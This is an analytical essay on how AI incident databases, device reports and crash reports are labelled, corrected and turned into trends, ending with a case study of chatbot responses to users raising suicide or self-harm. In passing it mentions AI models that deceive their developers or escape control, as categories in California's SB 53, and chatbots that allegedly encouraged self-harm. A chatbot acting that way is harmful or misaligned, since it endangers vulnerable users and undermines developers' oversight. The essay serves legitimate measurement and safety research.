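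Some AI failures can't appear in individual reports. Babic and colleagues give the example of a device that estimates an 80% chance of a disease for each of 100 patients, when only 30 of them have it. The device is badly miscalibrated, but a doctor who sees one healthy patient has no reason to report a malfunction, because the estimate allowed a 20% chance that the patient was healthy. To find the error, someone would have to compare the predictions with the outcomes for the whole group.

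### How labels change after an investigation

The main advantage of compulsory reporting should be that the manufacturer can find out what went wrong. In Sweden, manufacturers must investigate incidents that health workers report. This allowed Jabin, Steen and colleagues (2023), in *Assessing the healthcare quality issues for digital incident reporting in Sweden*, to classify 37 incidents involving health software twice, first from the health worker's description and then from the manufacturer's findings, and compare the labels.

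Two coders agreed very well both times. For the original descriptions, kappa was 0.87 for the type of problem, 0.86 for whether the main factor was human or technical, and 0.82 for the consequences. Many labels still changed after the investigation. Among the 33 incidents with enough information to compare, the label for the type of problem changed in about two-thirds, the human or technical label in 15, and the label for consequences in four.

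This is the clearest example so far of labels that are reliable but not valid. The coders understood the health workers' descriptions correctly, but the health workers could see only that a screen was blank or a result was wrong. The example also supports the view that news stories are a better guide to harm than to its cause. An AIID record resembles a health worker's description, so a kappa of 0.87 for failure mode in such records would not show that the coded causes were right.

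The manufacturer's version may also be wrong, since manufacturers have an interest in blaming users. But in this study, the labels of eight incidents changed from technical to human and those of six changed from human to technical, so the manufacturers were not simply blaming users. The sample is small and includes only incidents with a completed investigation.

### Signals instead of rates

Even perfectly coded device reports would not show how often a device harms patients. The FDA warns against using the reports to calculate rates, track trends over time or compare devices, because people don't report every event, reports contain errors, nobody has verified that the device caused the event, and the FDA doesn't know how often people use each device. The last reason is especially relevant to AI, where the number of products is growing quickly. The FDA had authorised 950 AI devices by August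 2024 and 1,357 by December 2025, according to *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* (Lunde, 2026). The number of reports about AI devices would probably have risen over those 16 months even if every device had become safer.

Drug and device regulators instead use reports to look for signals, meaning patterns that might point to an unknown risk. A common method is to check whether one kind of problem makes up an unusually large share of a product's reports. This is called disproportionality analysis, and its simplest measure is the proportional reporting ratio:

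PRR = [a / (a + b)] / [c / (c + d)]

Here a is the number of reports of the problem for the product, b is the number of its other reports, and c and d are the corresponding counts for all comparable products. Suppose an AI heart monitor has 200 reports, 20 of them about missed alarms, and all other heart monitors together have 10,000 reports, 200 of them about missed alarms.

| | Missed alarms | Other problems | Share of missed alarms |
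|---|---|---|---|
| AI monitor | 20 | 180 | 10% |
| All other monitors | 200 | 9,800 | 2% |

The ratio is 10% / 2% = 5. A widely used rule of thumb for drugs requires at least three reports, a ratio of at least 2, and a chi-squared statistic (a test of whether the difference could be due to chance) of at least 4. Chi-squared is about 60 in this example, so the monitor meets all three criteria. An investigator would then read the 20 narratives, ask the manufacturer for more information and look for other evidence. The ratio doesn't mean that the AI monitor misses five times as many alarms, because nobody has counted the patients who use the monitor.

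For this method, the accuracy of the codes matters less than whether manufacturers make the same errors. If every manufacturer files 60% of its missed alarms under "insufficient information", the shares drop to 4% and 0.8%, and the ratio is still 5. But if only the AI monitor's manufacturer does this, its share falls to 4% while the others' share stays at 2%. The ratio is then 2 and chi-squared is 3.9, so the signal narrowly fails the test.

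Reports about unrelated problems can also hide a signal. If the manufacturer adds 800 reports about flat batteries, the monitor will have missed just as many alarms, but missed alarms will make up only 20 of the 1,000 reports, or 2%, and the ratio will be 1.

### Crash reports on automated vehicles

Since 2021, NHTSA's Standing General Order has required the manufacturers, developers and operators it names to file crash reports. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* distinguishes two kinds of technology. An automated driving system (ADS), such as the one in a robotaxi, is meant to do all the driving under certain conditions. Level 2 driver assistance controls speed and steering, but the driver must pay attention at all times.

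For both kinds of system, a company must report a crash if the system was in use at any time in the 30 seconds before it and someone died or went to hospital, an airbag deployed, or the vehicle hit a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user. For an ADS, it must also report crashes in which a vehicle needed towing or property damage exceeded a threshold. Under the 30-second rule, the company has to establish whether the automation was on, which the vehicle's data can often show, without having to make the difficult judgment of whether it caused the crash.

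Companies differ in how much data they get from their cars. Robotaxis record a great deal, but many cars with Level 2 driver-assistance systems are privately owned and send little or nothing back to the manufacturer. The manufacturer may learn that the system was on during a crash only if the owner complains and says so. NHTSA warns that a company with better data may report more crashes simply because it knows about more of them. Ranking Level 2 systems by their number of reported crashes would therefore penalise the companies that monitor their cars most closely.

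Some entries are "unknown" because companies must report promptly, whether or not they have verified the information. A car may transmit that its airbag deployed but not whether the passengers were hurt. The company must file an update if it learns more, but it doesn't have to seek more information. Sometimes even the type of automation is unknown. NHTSA leaves those reports out of its charts for both kinds of technology and puts the ones with no reported type in a separate file.

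A crash can appear more than once in the data because companies update their reports and because several companies may report the same crash. Suppose a robotaxi hits a cyclist. The operator files a report, then files a new version when it learns that the cyclist broke an arm. The developer of the driving software has different information, so it reports as well. The data now have three entries for one crash. NHTSA adds an identifier to link them, but warns that it can be missing or wrong if, for example, a company entered the vehicle's identification number incorrectly.

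An amendment that took effect on 16 June 2025 changed several of these rules. Mondaq's *DOT and NHTSA Announce Autonomous Vehicle Framework* reports that the amendment extended a one-day reporting deadline to five days, which gives companies more time to find out what happened.

| | Before the amendment | Since the amendment | Likely effect on the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline for the most severe crashes | One day | Five days | Fewer unknown entries in first reports |
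| Less severe ADS crashes | No property damage threshold | Only above a threshold | Fewer crashes |
| Crashes involving several companies | Each company reports | Usually one company reports | Fewer duplicates |
| Updates | At set intervals, even without news | Only with new information | Fewer repeated versions |
| Months without a crash | Company reports anyway | No report | Fewer empty entries |

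Most of these changes improve the data, but they also make it harder to compare figures from before and after them. A fall in reported ADS crashes in the second half of 2025 could come entirely from the new threshold. NHTSA keeps the older reports in a separate archive, which makes it harder to combine the two periods by accident. The order was due to expire in April 2026, and Mondaq's *NHTSA to Propose Rule Codifying Crash Reporting Requirements for Automated Driving* describes a plan to make it permanent. NHTSA's published data run to 15 May 2026, so companies were still reporting after the April expiry date.

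Outsiders can check only some of the labels. A company can ask NHTSA to keep three fields confidential: the version of the automation, whether the vehicle was within the conditions it was designed for, and the narrative. A second coder would most need these fields to judge why a crash happened.

### From crash counts to crashes per mile

NHTSA doesn't require companies to report how many vehicles they run or how far those vehicles drive, so researchers have to get the mileage elsewhere to calculate crash rates. If one company has 60 crashes in 40 million miles and another has 20 in 5 million, the first has three times as many crashes but a lower rate (1.5 per million miles against 4).

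In a 2024 paper in *Traffic Injury Prevention*, a team led by Kristofer Kusano of Waymo compared the company's robotaxis with human drivers. In 7.1 million miles without a human driver, the robotaxis had 0.6 crashes with a reported injury per million miles, compared with 2.8 for human drivers, a reduction of 80%. The robotaxi rate is based on only about four crashes, so its 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 0.15 to 1.4 per million miles, but even the top of that range is half the human rate. A 2025 follow-up covered 56.7 million miles and found 92% fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than its human benchmark.

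This is far stronger evidence than any count of robotaxi incidents in the AIID, but it depends on several assumptions, including one about how many crashes human drivers never report. Companies must report even fairly minor robotaxi crashes, while many human drivers exchange details and leave. If police never hear about 32% of injury crashes, correcting for this raises a recorded human rate of 1.9 per million miles to 2.8. That alone would raise the robotaxis' apparent advantage from about 70% to 80%.

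The comparison also has to count crashed vehicles for both robotaxis and human drivers. A crash between two human drivers involves two vehicles, so it counts twice in a rate per vehicle mile. Driving conditions should be similar, too. Researchers can choose human drivers in the same cities, but the robotaxis may still drive on different streets, at different hours or in better weather. The crash reports are public, but Waymo supplied the mileage and employed most of the researchers.

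This evidence doesn't show whether robotaxis cause fewer deaths. There are roughly 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles driven in the US, so fewer than one would be expected if average drivers covered 56.7 million miles. A fleet would need to drive several hundred million miles before its death rate could be usefully compared with that of human drivers.

Level 2 systems are even harder to compare fairly, because drivers tend to switch them on when driving is easy and researchers would need to know the miles driven with the system on. Exposure is harder to estimate for chatbots, because their use has no unit as simple as a mile.

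### What the new AI laws will add

The EU AI Act will extend compulsory reporting well beyond devices and cars. Its definition of a serious incident, as quoted by Sidhu and colleagues, covers events that lead directly or indirectly to one of the following:

- death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of legal obligations that protect fundamental rights
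- serious harm to property or the environment.

The deadline is two days for disruption of critical infrastructure, ten for a death and 15 for other harms. Companies will therefore have to choose a category very early, when labels are least dependable. If AI incidents resemble the Swedish software incidents, the first report will usually be right about the harm but often wrong about the cause.

The duty covers "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring or medical care, and the most powerful general-purpose models. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, July 2026) reports that an amendment has postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the system. Large numbers of reports are therefore unlikely before 2028.

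California's SB 53 is much narrower. Mengesha and colleagues point out that it applies to only a handful of companies that develop the most advanced models. These companies must report four kinds of "critical safety incident": unauthorised access to a model's weights that results in death or injury, harm from a catastrophic risk, loss of control of a model that causes death or injury, and a model that deceives its developer in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. The last requires no actual harm. Companies have 15 days to report, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. According to Sidhu and colleagues, New York's RAISE Act, which applies from 2027, uses the same definition of a critical safety incident.

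Most of the incidents described so far would not have to be reported under either law. The scammer in Miaoli was not using a high-risk system, and nobody died when hackers got Meta's chatbot to give them Instagram accounts. Most misuse will probably remain outside mandatory reporting. The EU duty is more likely to cover cases like the Dutch benefits scandal, where a public authority's system violated people's rights.

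Very little of this will be public. European authorities don't have to publish the reports, and Mengesha and colleagues note that they don't have to pool them either. SB 53 exempts incident reports from California's public records law and requires the state's emergency services office to produce an anonymised summary each year from 2027. A summary might give the number of incidents in each category, but readers won't be able to check whether the incidents were categorised correctly. Lalani and colleagues could find deaths filed under the wrong event type only because the FDA publishes the narrative along with the event type.

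## How coding errors distort shares, rankings and trends

Lalani and colleagues estimate that the event type in FDA device reports has a sensitivity of about 83%, meaning that it correctly labels about 83% of deaths as deaths. Specificity is the share of other records that are correctly not labeled as deaths. With both figures, a researcher can work out how far coding errors have shifted a published percentage, and sometimes correct it. AI incident databases rarely publish either figure, so the numbers below are invented for illustration unless a source is named.

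### From the true share to the observed share

If p is the true share of records in a category, the share that a coder will report is:

observed share = sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p)

The first part of the observed share is the true cases that the coder catches, and the second is the false alarms. Suppose 100 of 1,000 records really involve physical harm, so the true share, p, is 10%. A coder with a sensitivity of 0.80 labels 80 of them correctly. With a specificity of 0.95, the coder also wrongly labels 5% of the other 900, or 45 records, as physical harm. The observed share is therefore 12.5%, and 45 of the 125 labeled records (36%) don't involve physical harm.

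Missed cases and false ones partly cancel out in the total. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) show in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* that an imperfect coder overstates low shares and understates high ones. With the error rates in this example, the switch happens at a true share of 20%, where the coder misses 40 cases and adds 40 false ones, so the total is correct.

| True share | Observed share |
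|---|---|
| 1% | 5.8% |
| 10% | 12.5% |
| 20% | 20% |
| 50% | 42.5% |

Coding errors distort the shares of rare harms most. A harm in 1% of records appears almost six times as common as it is, because so many other records can be mislabelled as having it.

### Working back to the true share

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published the reverse calculation in 1978:

true share = (observed share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

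In the example, this gives (0.125 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.075 / 0.75, or 10%.

Researchers already use this correction for language models. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) tested GPT-5.4 on 164 pairs of items from reviews of scientific papers. The model correctly identified 61 of the 70 similar pairs (a sensitivity of 0.871) and 91 of the 94 dissimilar pairs (a specificity of 0.968). The researchers then corrected the model's results for 65,704 pairs, on the stated assumption that its error rates were the same throughout.

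The correction fails if a coder labels true cases and other records as cases at the same rate, because the denominator is then zero and the labels contain no information about the true share. The correction can also give an impossible result. A coder with a specificity of 0.95 should label about 5% of records as cases even if none are, so an observed share of 4% gives a corrected share of −1.3%. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) explains that such results can mean the error rates came from data too different from the data being corrected.

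Coding errors are harder to correct for when a coder finds no cases. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes an automated checker that flagged no problems in one batch of conversations with AI agents, which left no count to correct. If 5% of records are true cases and a coder catches only a fifth of them, with no false alarms, there is a 61% chance that the coder will flag none in a batch of 50 records.

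Even when the formula works, the answer may be too uncertain to use. In an example from Edwards and colleagues, 12 of 225 pregnant women and girls surveyed (5.3%) tested positive for HIV on a rapid test. The corrected figure is 2.4%, but its standard error is 3.7 percentage points, so the 95% confidence interval runs from zero to almost 10%. The test's validation study included 221 people with HIV and only 32 without it. The specificity estimate, which rests on those 32 people, accounts for about four-fifths of the uncertainty, because most people in the survey don't have HIV and a small error in specificity affects all of them.

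### A trend with no change in events

Suppose the database with the 12.5% share replaces its coder the following year with one who has the same sensitivity but a specificity of 0.90. The observed share of physical harm rises to 0.08 + 0.09 = 17%, an apparent increase of more than a third, although the true share is still 10%.

Correcting each year's share with its own coder's error rates gives 10% in both years. Applying the old coder's rates to the new labels instead gives 16% for the second year, so the false rise grows from 4.5 points before correction to 6 points after it. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) explains that the correction divides by sensitivity + specificity − 1, which magnifies any mismatch in the error rates more when the coder is less accurate. An analyst can't correct each year of the OECD monitor's data with its own error rates, because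 only the monitor's old software has published rates.

Keeping the same coder avoids false trends if the error rates stay constant, but it can easily hide real ones. Under that condition, the observed change equals the true change multiplied by (sensitivity + specificity − 1), as *Beyond survivorship bias* (2026) derives for a classifier used in drug discovery. With the original coder, a rise in the true share from 10% to 20% appears as a rise from 12.5% to 20%. If a rare harm doubles from 1% to 2%, the observed share goes from 5.75% to 6.5%, a relative increase of only 13%.

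Trends can also come from a change in the kinds of events being published. In the Agent Incident Registry, Kumar and colleagues found actual harm in 92 of 110 attacks or attempted attacks observed in real use, but in only 2 of 199 flaws that researchers had disclosed responsibly. At those rates, if a year had 50 of each, 42% of its records would involve actual harm. If researchers disclosed 150 flaws the next year and the number of attacks stayed at 50, that share would fall to 22%, even though every label was correct and no fewer people were harmed.

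### A ranking in the wrong order

Missing names can reverse a ranking of companies. Suppose a robotaxi company is involved in 100 incidents and the maker of an image generator in 200. Fake pictures are harder to trace than cars, so the sources name the robotaxi company in 90 of its incidents and the image generator's maker in only 50. The robotaxi company then ranks first, though it was involved in half as many incidents. Gaps like these are realistic, since almost 45% of the misuse incidents that Allmendinger and colleagues coded have no named actor.

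The table shows 90 incidents for one company, 50 for another and 160 with no company named. The gap between the two companies is 40, so the 160 incidents could easily reverse their order. Anyone publishing a ranking could compare the gap with the number of incidents that name no company, without estimating error rates.

A ranking by percentage can put companies in the wrong order even when every company is named. Suppose 12% of company A's incidents are severe and 10% of company B's. The coder's sensitivity is 0.80 for both, but articles about B are vaguer, so specificity is 0.97 for A and 0.92 for B. The observed shares are 12.2% for A and 15.2% for B, so B wrongly ranks above A. If an analyst corrects both shares with the average specificity, they become 9.0% and 13.0%, and the gap widens from 3 points to 4.

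Fiedler found a reversal like this in real data. Two language models answered biology questions, and other models judged whether the answers were right. The judges marked one model's answers much more accurately than the other's. A correction that used the same error rates for both produced a confident but wrong ranking of the two models' accuracy.

### Why kappa can't supply the correction

Most of the reliability studies covered so far report kappa instead of sensitivity and specificity. *High Agreement and High Prevalence* explains that kappa depends on the true share as well as on each coder's sensitivity and specificity. Many combinations of these values produce the same kappa. In the table below, the two coders in each pair have the same error rates and make their mistakes independently.

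| | First pair | Second pair |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 0.80 | 0.57 |
| Specificity | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| True share | 10% | 10% |
| Observed share | 12.5% | 6.6% |

Someone who knows only the kappa can't tell whether to adjust the published share up or down.

A category with a higher kappa can have a less reliable share. For *BAIT* (2026), two people read 50 news articles and marked features that might bias a reader. They marked appeals to popularity in three and four articles (6% and 8%), with a kappa of only 0.23. For negative framing, kappa was 0.47, but one person marked 24 articles (48%) and the other 11 (22%). The low kappa matters to anyone who wants a list of articles that appeal to popularity. For estimating how common each feature is, negative framing is the bigger problem, because one person had a much lower threshold for it.

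A full table of counts also shows such differences. *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology* (Kowalska, Holz and colleagues, 2026) describes two vets who examined the left eyes of 60 dogs to decide which were fit for breeding. They disagreed about seven dogs, and the same vet was more lenient in six of those cases. This suggests that the vets applied different standards, though with only seven disagreements it could be chance.

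Whether errors are random or systematic matters more for comparisons than how many there are. Random errors are equally likely for every company, year and type of source. They shift the overall share, as in the 12.5% example, but they only shrink the differences between groups. Systematic errors are more common in some groups than in others, so they can create a difference or reverse one.

In *Reliability Measurement without Limits*, Reidsma and Carletta (2008) simulated random and systematic coding errors by training a classifier on labels with deliberate mistakes. Random mistakes had little effect on the classifier, even at a low kappa. When the simulated coder overused one label, the classifier learned to overuse it too, and its test scores were too high because the test labels had the same flaw. Where the real pattern in the data was weak, this could happen even with a kappa above 0.8.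 They recommend looking for patterns in the disagreements. For incident data, this could mean checking whether coders disagree more about some companies, years or languages.

*Large Language Model Hacking* (2025) tested how often labels from language models lead researchers to wrong statistical conclusions. The risk was 31% even for the largest models in the study, which are now out of date. This risk did not correlate with how well human coders agreed on the same task, so a high human kappa does not guarantee that conclusions from a model's labels will be right.

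### What an audit would buy

To measure sensitivity and specificity, people have to label a sample of records carefully and compare their labels with the database's. A sample of ten, as in the MIT pilot, is far too small, because with seven matches the true rate of agreement could be from about 35% to 93%.

The next table shows the precision that larger random samples would give in the original example, assuming that the auditors' labels are correct and that the database's coder has labelled every record. All ranges are 95% confidence intervals.

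| Records audited | True cases among them | Sensitivity (true value 80%) | Specificity (true value 95%) | Corrected share (true value 10%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 20 | 56–94% | 91–98% | ± 4.5 points |
| 400 | 40 | 64–91% | 92–97% | ± 3.2 points |
| 1,000 | 100 | 71–87% | 93–96% | ± 2.0 points |

An audit of 400 records would take each auditor about 67 hours at ten minutes a record. That sample would be large enough to show that the true share is nearer 10% than 20%, but not to detect a rise from 10% to 12%.

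For a single overall share, the auditors' labels are slightly more precise than the corrected figure, because 400 randomly chosen records give a margin of 2.9 points without any correction. Combining the audit with the database's labels cuts the margin to about 2.1 points. In this method, the fraction of labelled records that are right and the fraction of unlabelled ones that are missed cases are estimated from the audit and applied to the whole database. In Fiedler's simulations, a related method called PPI++ was more dependable than the Rogan–Gladen correction. Lee and colleagues prefer Rogan–Gladen because it still works when the audited records have a different mix of cases from the database, provided the coder's error rates are the same in both. An incident database can draw its audit sample from its own records, so the combined method is usually the better choice.

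Random sampling gives imprecise estimates of sensitivity for rare categories. Suppose a database has 10,000 records, 1% of which involve a death, and the coder has the same error rates as before. A random sample of 400 would include about four deaths. If the coder had correctly coded three of them, the sensitivity could be anything from 19% to 99%.

The auditors don't yet know which records are true cases, but they can pick more of the records that the coder labelled as deaths. There would be 575 of these, 80 of them correct. An audit of 100 of them would find about 14 correct, which puts the number of real deaths among the 575 between 45 and 129. The other 300 audited records could come from the 9,425 that the coder did not label as deaths.

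Those 9,425 records contain 20 missed deaths, and a random sample of 300 would probably include one at most. If the auditors found none, as many as 94 could still be missing, which is more than the coder caught. Oversampling unlabelled records that a second model flags or that contain words such as "killed" would therefore help. The auditors would then need to weight each group by its size in the database. If they counted 14 deaths in 400 records without weighting, they would report a share of 3.5% instead of 1%.

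These intervals also assume that errors in different records are independent, which is doubtful when many records come from one source. Of the 336 records in the Agent Incident Registry in which a generative AI agent acted, 81 (24%) involved actual harm. Kumar and colleagues give an interval of 20% to 29% if the records are independent, but 15% to 38% when they allow for dependence between records from the same website. An audit should include many sources and allow for this dependence when calculating its margins of error.

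### Incidents that no recoding can recover

An audit can only check incidents that were recorded. Mengesha and colleagues point out that biases multiply across the steps from harm to database, so a type of harm that is half as likely as others to pass each of two steps ends up with a quarter of its proper weight. Jiao and colleagues think their data on children under-count harms that build up slowly, such as emotional dependence on a chatbot, because there is rarely a single event to report.

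Reporting also changes over time. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), which uses AIID counts in an index for insurers, describes two opposing effects. Public interest in AI leads to more reports, while incidents attract less coverage as AI becomes routine. Its authors suspect the second effect is much stronger, but they don't measure either. If 1,000 incidents happen every year and the share that becomes public rises from 10% to 15%, the database will grow 50% faster even though incidents are no more frequent, and perfect labels would not reveal this.

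Researchers can calculate how much the missing incidents could matter. *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (Srivastava and Sah, 2026) recommends partial identification, a method from the economist Charles Manski. The researcher works out the lowest and highest answers that the missing incidents allow, without guessing what those incidents are like. If u is the fraction of incidents that go unreported and s is the share of a category among the recorded ones, the true share lies between (1 − u) × s and (1 − u) × s + u.

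Suppose an audit has corrected the share of incidents involving physical harm in a database of 1,000 records to 10%, and another 1,000 incidents went unreported. If none of the missing incidents involved physical harm, the true share is 100 out of 2,000, or 5%. If all of them did, it is 1,100 out of 2,000, or 55%. The gap between these bounds always equals the fraction of incidents that went unreported, so with 90% unreported, the bounds are 1% and 91%. The margin left by the audit of 400 records is much smaller, at about 3 points either way.

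Bounds this wide are valid but not very useful, and narrowing them takes outside knowledge. If physical harm is at least as likely to be reported as other harm, its true share is at most 10%. If it is also no more than three times as likely to be reported, its true share is at least 3.6%, even if 90% of incidents are missing. Readers may dispute either assumption, but surveys or hospital records could test both. Quoting 10% as the share among all AI incidents also assumes that physical harm is exactly as likely to be reported as other harm, which news coverage gives little reason to believe.

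## Measuring a trend in chatbot responses about suicide and self-harm

Raw incident counts can change because reporting, use or harm has changed. Mengesha and colleagues try to separate these causes in what seems to be the fullest published attempt to turn incident records into a trend. Their main example is how chatbots respond to users who bring up suicide or self-harm. They conclude that harmful responses probably became less common per conversation between 2024 and 2025, although the total number rose. The incident records contribute almost nothing to that conclusion, which depends on figures from OpenAI.

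### A question in four parts

Mengesha and colleagues start by making the analyst write a precise question with four parts, which they abbreviate to SORT.

| Part | What it defines | In the chatbot study |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Who or what is at risk | Conversations between US users and conversational AI systems |
| Opportunity | What makes the harm possible | The user seeks support about suicidal thoughts or self-harm |
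| Risk event | The harm to count | The system encourages the suicidal thoughts or self-harm, or fails to discourage them |
| Timeframe | The period | One calendar year, 2024 or 2025 |

The risk event here is a bad response, whether or not the user later comes to harm, so the total will be far higher than any count of deaths. A narrower question about suicides among teenagers would match very few records. Many other records would match only in part, such as those of adult suicides, and a large number of partial matches suggests that the question may be too narrow.

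The analyst then estimates harm (the number of risk events) and exposure (the number of opportunities) for each period. The estimates fall into four tiers by strength of evidence.

| Tier | Evidence | Example or condition |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Direct measurement | Crash reports that companies must file |
| 2 | Several partial sources combined | Census data multiplied by the share of people who say in a survey that scammers have contacted them |
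| 3 | A plausible range from experts | No public figures support even a rough estimate |
| 4 | No estimate | The experts can't agree, or their range spans more than a factor of 100 |

Dividing estimated harm by estimated exposure gives a rate. The question falls into one of four categories, depending on whether the rate and the exposure are each rising or falling. Confidence in the result is only as high as confidence in the weaker of the two estimates.

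| | Exposure rising | Exposure falling |
|---|---|---|
| Harm per exposure rising | Escalating | Concentrating |
| Harm per exposure falling | Mitigating | Receding |

If the analyst can't establish either trend, the question is "unclassifiable". Mengesha and colleagues treat this as a finding, because it identifies missing data that a regulator could demand. They also worry that officials might use the label as an excuse to do nothing.

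An incident database can get a trend right even when its totals are far too low. If it captures one harmful event in 1,000 in both years, the percentage change between the years is still correct. The trend becomes unreliable when the share of events captured changes, as it probably did for chatbots and suicide once families began to sue.

Mengesha and colleagues handle flat trends less well. In their simple grid, a rising rate with flat exposure counts as escalating. In their version that calculates a probability for each category, a change of less than about 5% in either trend counts as unclassifiable. A harm that doubled among a constant number of users would therefore be escalating in the first version and almost entirely unclassifiable in the second.

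### What the incident records contribute

To find relevant incidents, Mengesha and colleagues had a small language model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, compare each database record with the question. By default, the model receives only the title, the description and the named parties. It marks whether the subject and the risk event match, and gives a minimum and maximum number of harmful events for the record. The results vary greatly depending on what one counts.

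| Measure | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching records in the AIID | 2 | 12 | 6 times |
| Harmful events in those records | 2 | 10,014–110,025 | At least 5,000 times |
| Matching records in AIM | 8 | 77 | Almost 10 times |
| Individual cases in AIM after cleaning | 1 | 3 | 3 times |

The 5,000-fold rise comes from composite records, which describe a pattern rather than a single event. Both AIID matches in 2024 are individual suicides. The 12 matches in 2025 are six individual cases of suicide, self-harm or suicidal thoughts, three safety tests in which chatbots gave harmful responses, and three composites.

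One composite incident probably accounts for nearly all of the 10,014. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 975* covers at least 10,000 chatbots that allegedly promote eating disorders, self-harm or the sexual exploitation of minors. The figure comes from *Character Flaws*, a report by Graphika, a company that studies online communities. The report describes the chatbots as sexualised minors or as engaging in harmful role-play. The 10,000 are chatbots rather than conversations, and many may have had nothing to do with self-harm.

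The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1253* covers OpenAI's disclosure that hundreds of thousands of users a week show signs of mania, psychosis, suicidal thoughts or emotional dependence. That figure is worldwide, while the question is about the US. It also mostly measures exposure, since a user who mentions suicide may well get a good response. The third composite concerns a warning by the American Psychological Association about chatbots that pose as therapists. According to The New York Times' *Human Therapists Prepare for Battle Against A.I. Pretenders* (2025), the association's chief executive cited court cases involving two teenagers.

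In AIM, duplicates also inflate the count. The OECD's *OpenAI Faces Lawsuits Over ChatGPT-Linked Suicides and Psychological Harm* (2025), dated 6 November 2025, covers seven lawsuits in California. A second record from that day, *Lawsuits Allege ChatGPT Encouraged Suicides, Leading to Harm and Legal Action*, seems to cover the same lawsuits and some others. A third, *OpenAI Faces Lawsuits Over ChatGPT's Role in Suicides and Mental Health Crises*, covers the seven lawsuits again and is dated five days later, just outside the software's four-day window. Someone counting records would find three incidents, none of which is an individual case.

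Mengesha and colleagues use the incident records only as a lower bound, reasoning that the true harm can't be less than what the databases have recorded. That holds only if every recorded event happened and fits the question. The figure of 10,014 is not a safe lower bound, because most of what it counts doesn't seem to fit the question. The six individual cases are a better lower bound, though cases like these often depend on allegations that no court has tested.

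Lower bounds are also a poor guide to trends. Individual cases in the AIID rose from two to six, but with so few cases the 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of almost half to a thirtyfold rise. The matching program is not supposed to report a trend when either period has fewer than three full matches, so by that rule the AIID can't be used to measure one here. AIM meets the threshold if records are counted (8 and 77), but not if individual cases are counted (1 and 3).

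### The estimate from company and survey data

For the actual estimate, Mengesha and colleagues turned to company figures and surveys, which is Tier 2 evidence.

| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations about suicide or self-harm (exposure) | 4 million | 12 million | 3 times |
| Harmful responses (harm) | 2.4 million | 4 million | 1.7 times |
| Harmful responses per conversation | 60% | 33% | Down 44% |

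The category is "mitigating" because the rate fell while exposure rose. The name is easy to misread, since by the same estimate the number of harmful conversations still rose by 1.6 million from 2024 to 2025.

The records in the two incident databases have no visible effect on this result. The calculation treats the number in the database as the lowest possible harm figure, but even the inflated 10,014 is only 0.25% of 4 million.

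Mengesha and colleagues estimate a 58.6% probability that the trend is mitigating, 31.6% that it is unclassifiable, and 9.8% that it is escalating. To get such figures, the analyst gives each of the four estimates an uncertainty factor. A factor of 2 means the true value has a 95% chance of lying between half and twice the estimate. A program then repeatedly draws random values from these ranges and classifies each draw. Factors of 2 for harm and 1.5 for exposure reproduce the published probabilities to within about half a percentage point.

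With those factors, about 82% of the draws are mitigating, 14% are escalating and 4% are flat. The published mitigating share is lower, at 58.6%, because the method then applies a penalty for draws that point in opposite directions. It subtracts the escalating share from the mitigating share, which leaves about 69% when calculated from unrounded figures, and divides that between the two categories in their original proportions. The rest becomes unclassifiable. Most of the 31.6% classed that way therefore reflects doubt about the direction of the rate, and very little comes from flat draws.

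The penalty is a reasonable precaution, but it means that 58.6% is not the chance that the rate fell. The analyst also sets the uncertainty factors by judgment, because Mengesha and colleagues have no formal way to derive them from the evidence.

### OpenAI's figures and their limits

The estimate relies heavily on OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), a post about changes to its models. OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of people who use ChatGPT in a given week have conversations that include explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. It also published several measures of how often its models respond badly.

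Neither kind of figure quite fits the question. The 0.15% is a share of people, while the question is about conversations, and one person can have dozens. It covers explicit signs of planning or intent, which is narrower than seeking support about suicidal thoughts or self-harm. OpenAI gave the figure only for autumn 2025, so using it for 2024 means assuming the share was the same a year earlier.

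Such rare conversations are also hard to detect. If a detector wrongly flagged one user in 2,000 and nobody corrected for it, a third of the 0.15% would be false alarms. OpenAI acknowledges the problem and warns that its estimates may change materially as its methods improve.

The failure rates are a bigger concern. OpenAI chose its test conversations because they were likely to produce bad responses, and it cautions that the error rates are "not representative of average production traffic". Even so, its automated test scored the August 2025 version of GPT-5 at 77% compliant with the desired behaviour and the October version at 91%. A failure rate of 33% across all such conversations in 2025 therefore looks high, unless older models and other companies' chatbots did much worse. OpenAI's standard is also stricter than the question's, because a response can discourage self-harm and still not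 fully comply for another reason.

People don't fully agree on what a bad response is, either. The clinicians who rated responses for OpenAI agreed 71–77% of the time. If they marked half of the responses as undesirable, their kappa would be about 0.42 to 0.54, similar to the agreement between doctors on whether harm to a patient was preventable.

If these errors were the same in both years, they would mostly cancel out, but the timing of the improvement would still affect the trend. OpenAI reported an estimated 65% reduction in responses about suicide and self-harm that fell short of its standard. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025) compares the 15 August version with the update behind this improvement, which came out on 3 October. People who used ChatGPT in the first nine months of 2025 therefore did not benefit from the update. Responses may have improved earlier, but OpenAI's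 post doesn't directly compare the August version with GPT-4o, the model that GPT-5 replaced.

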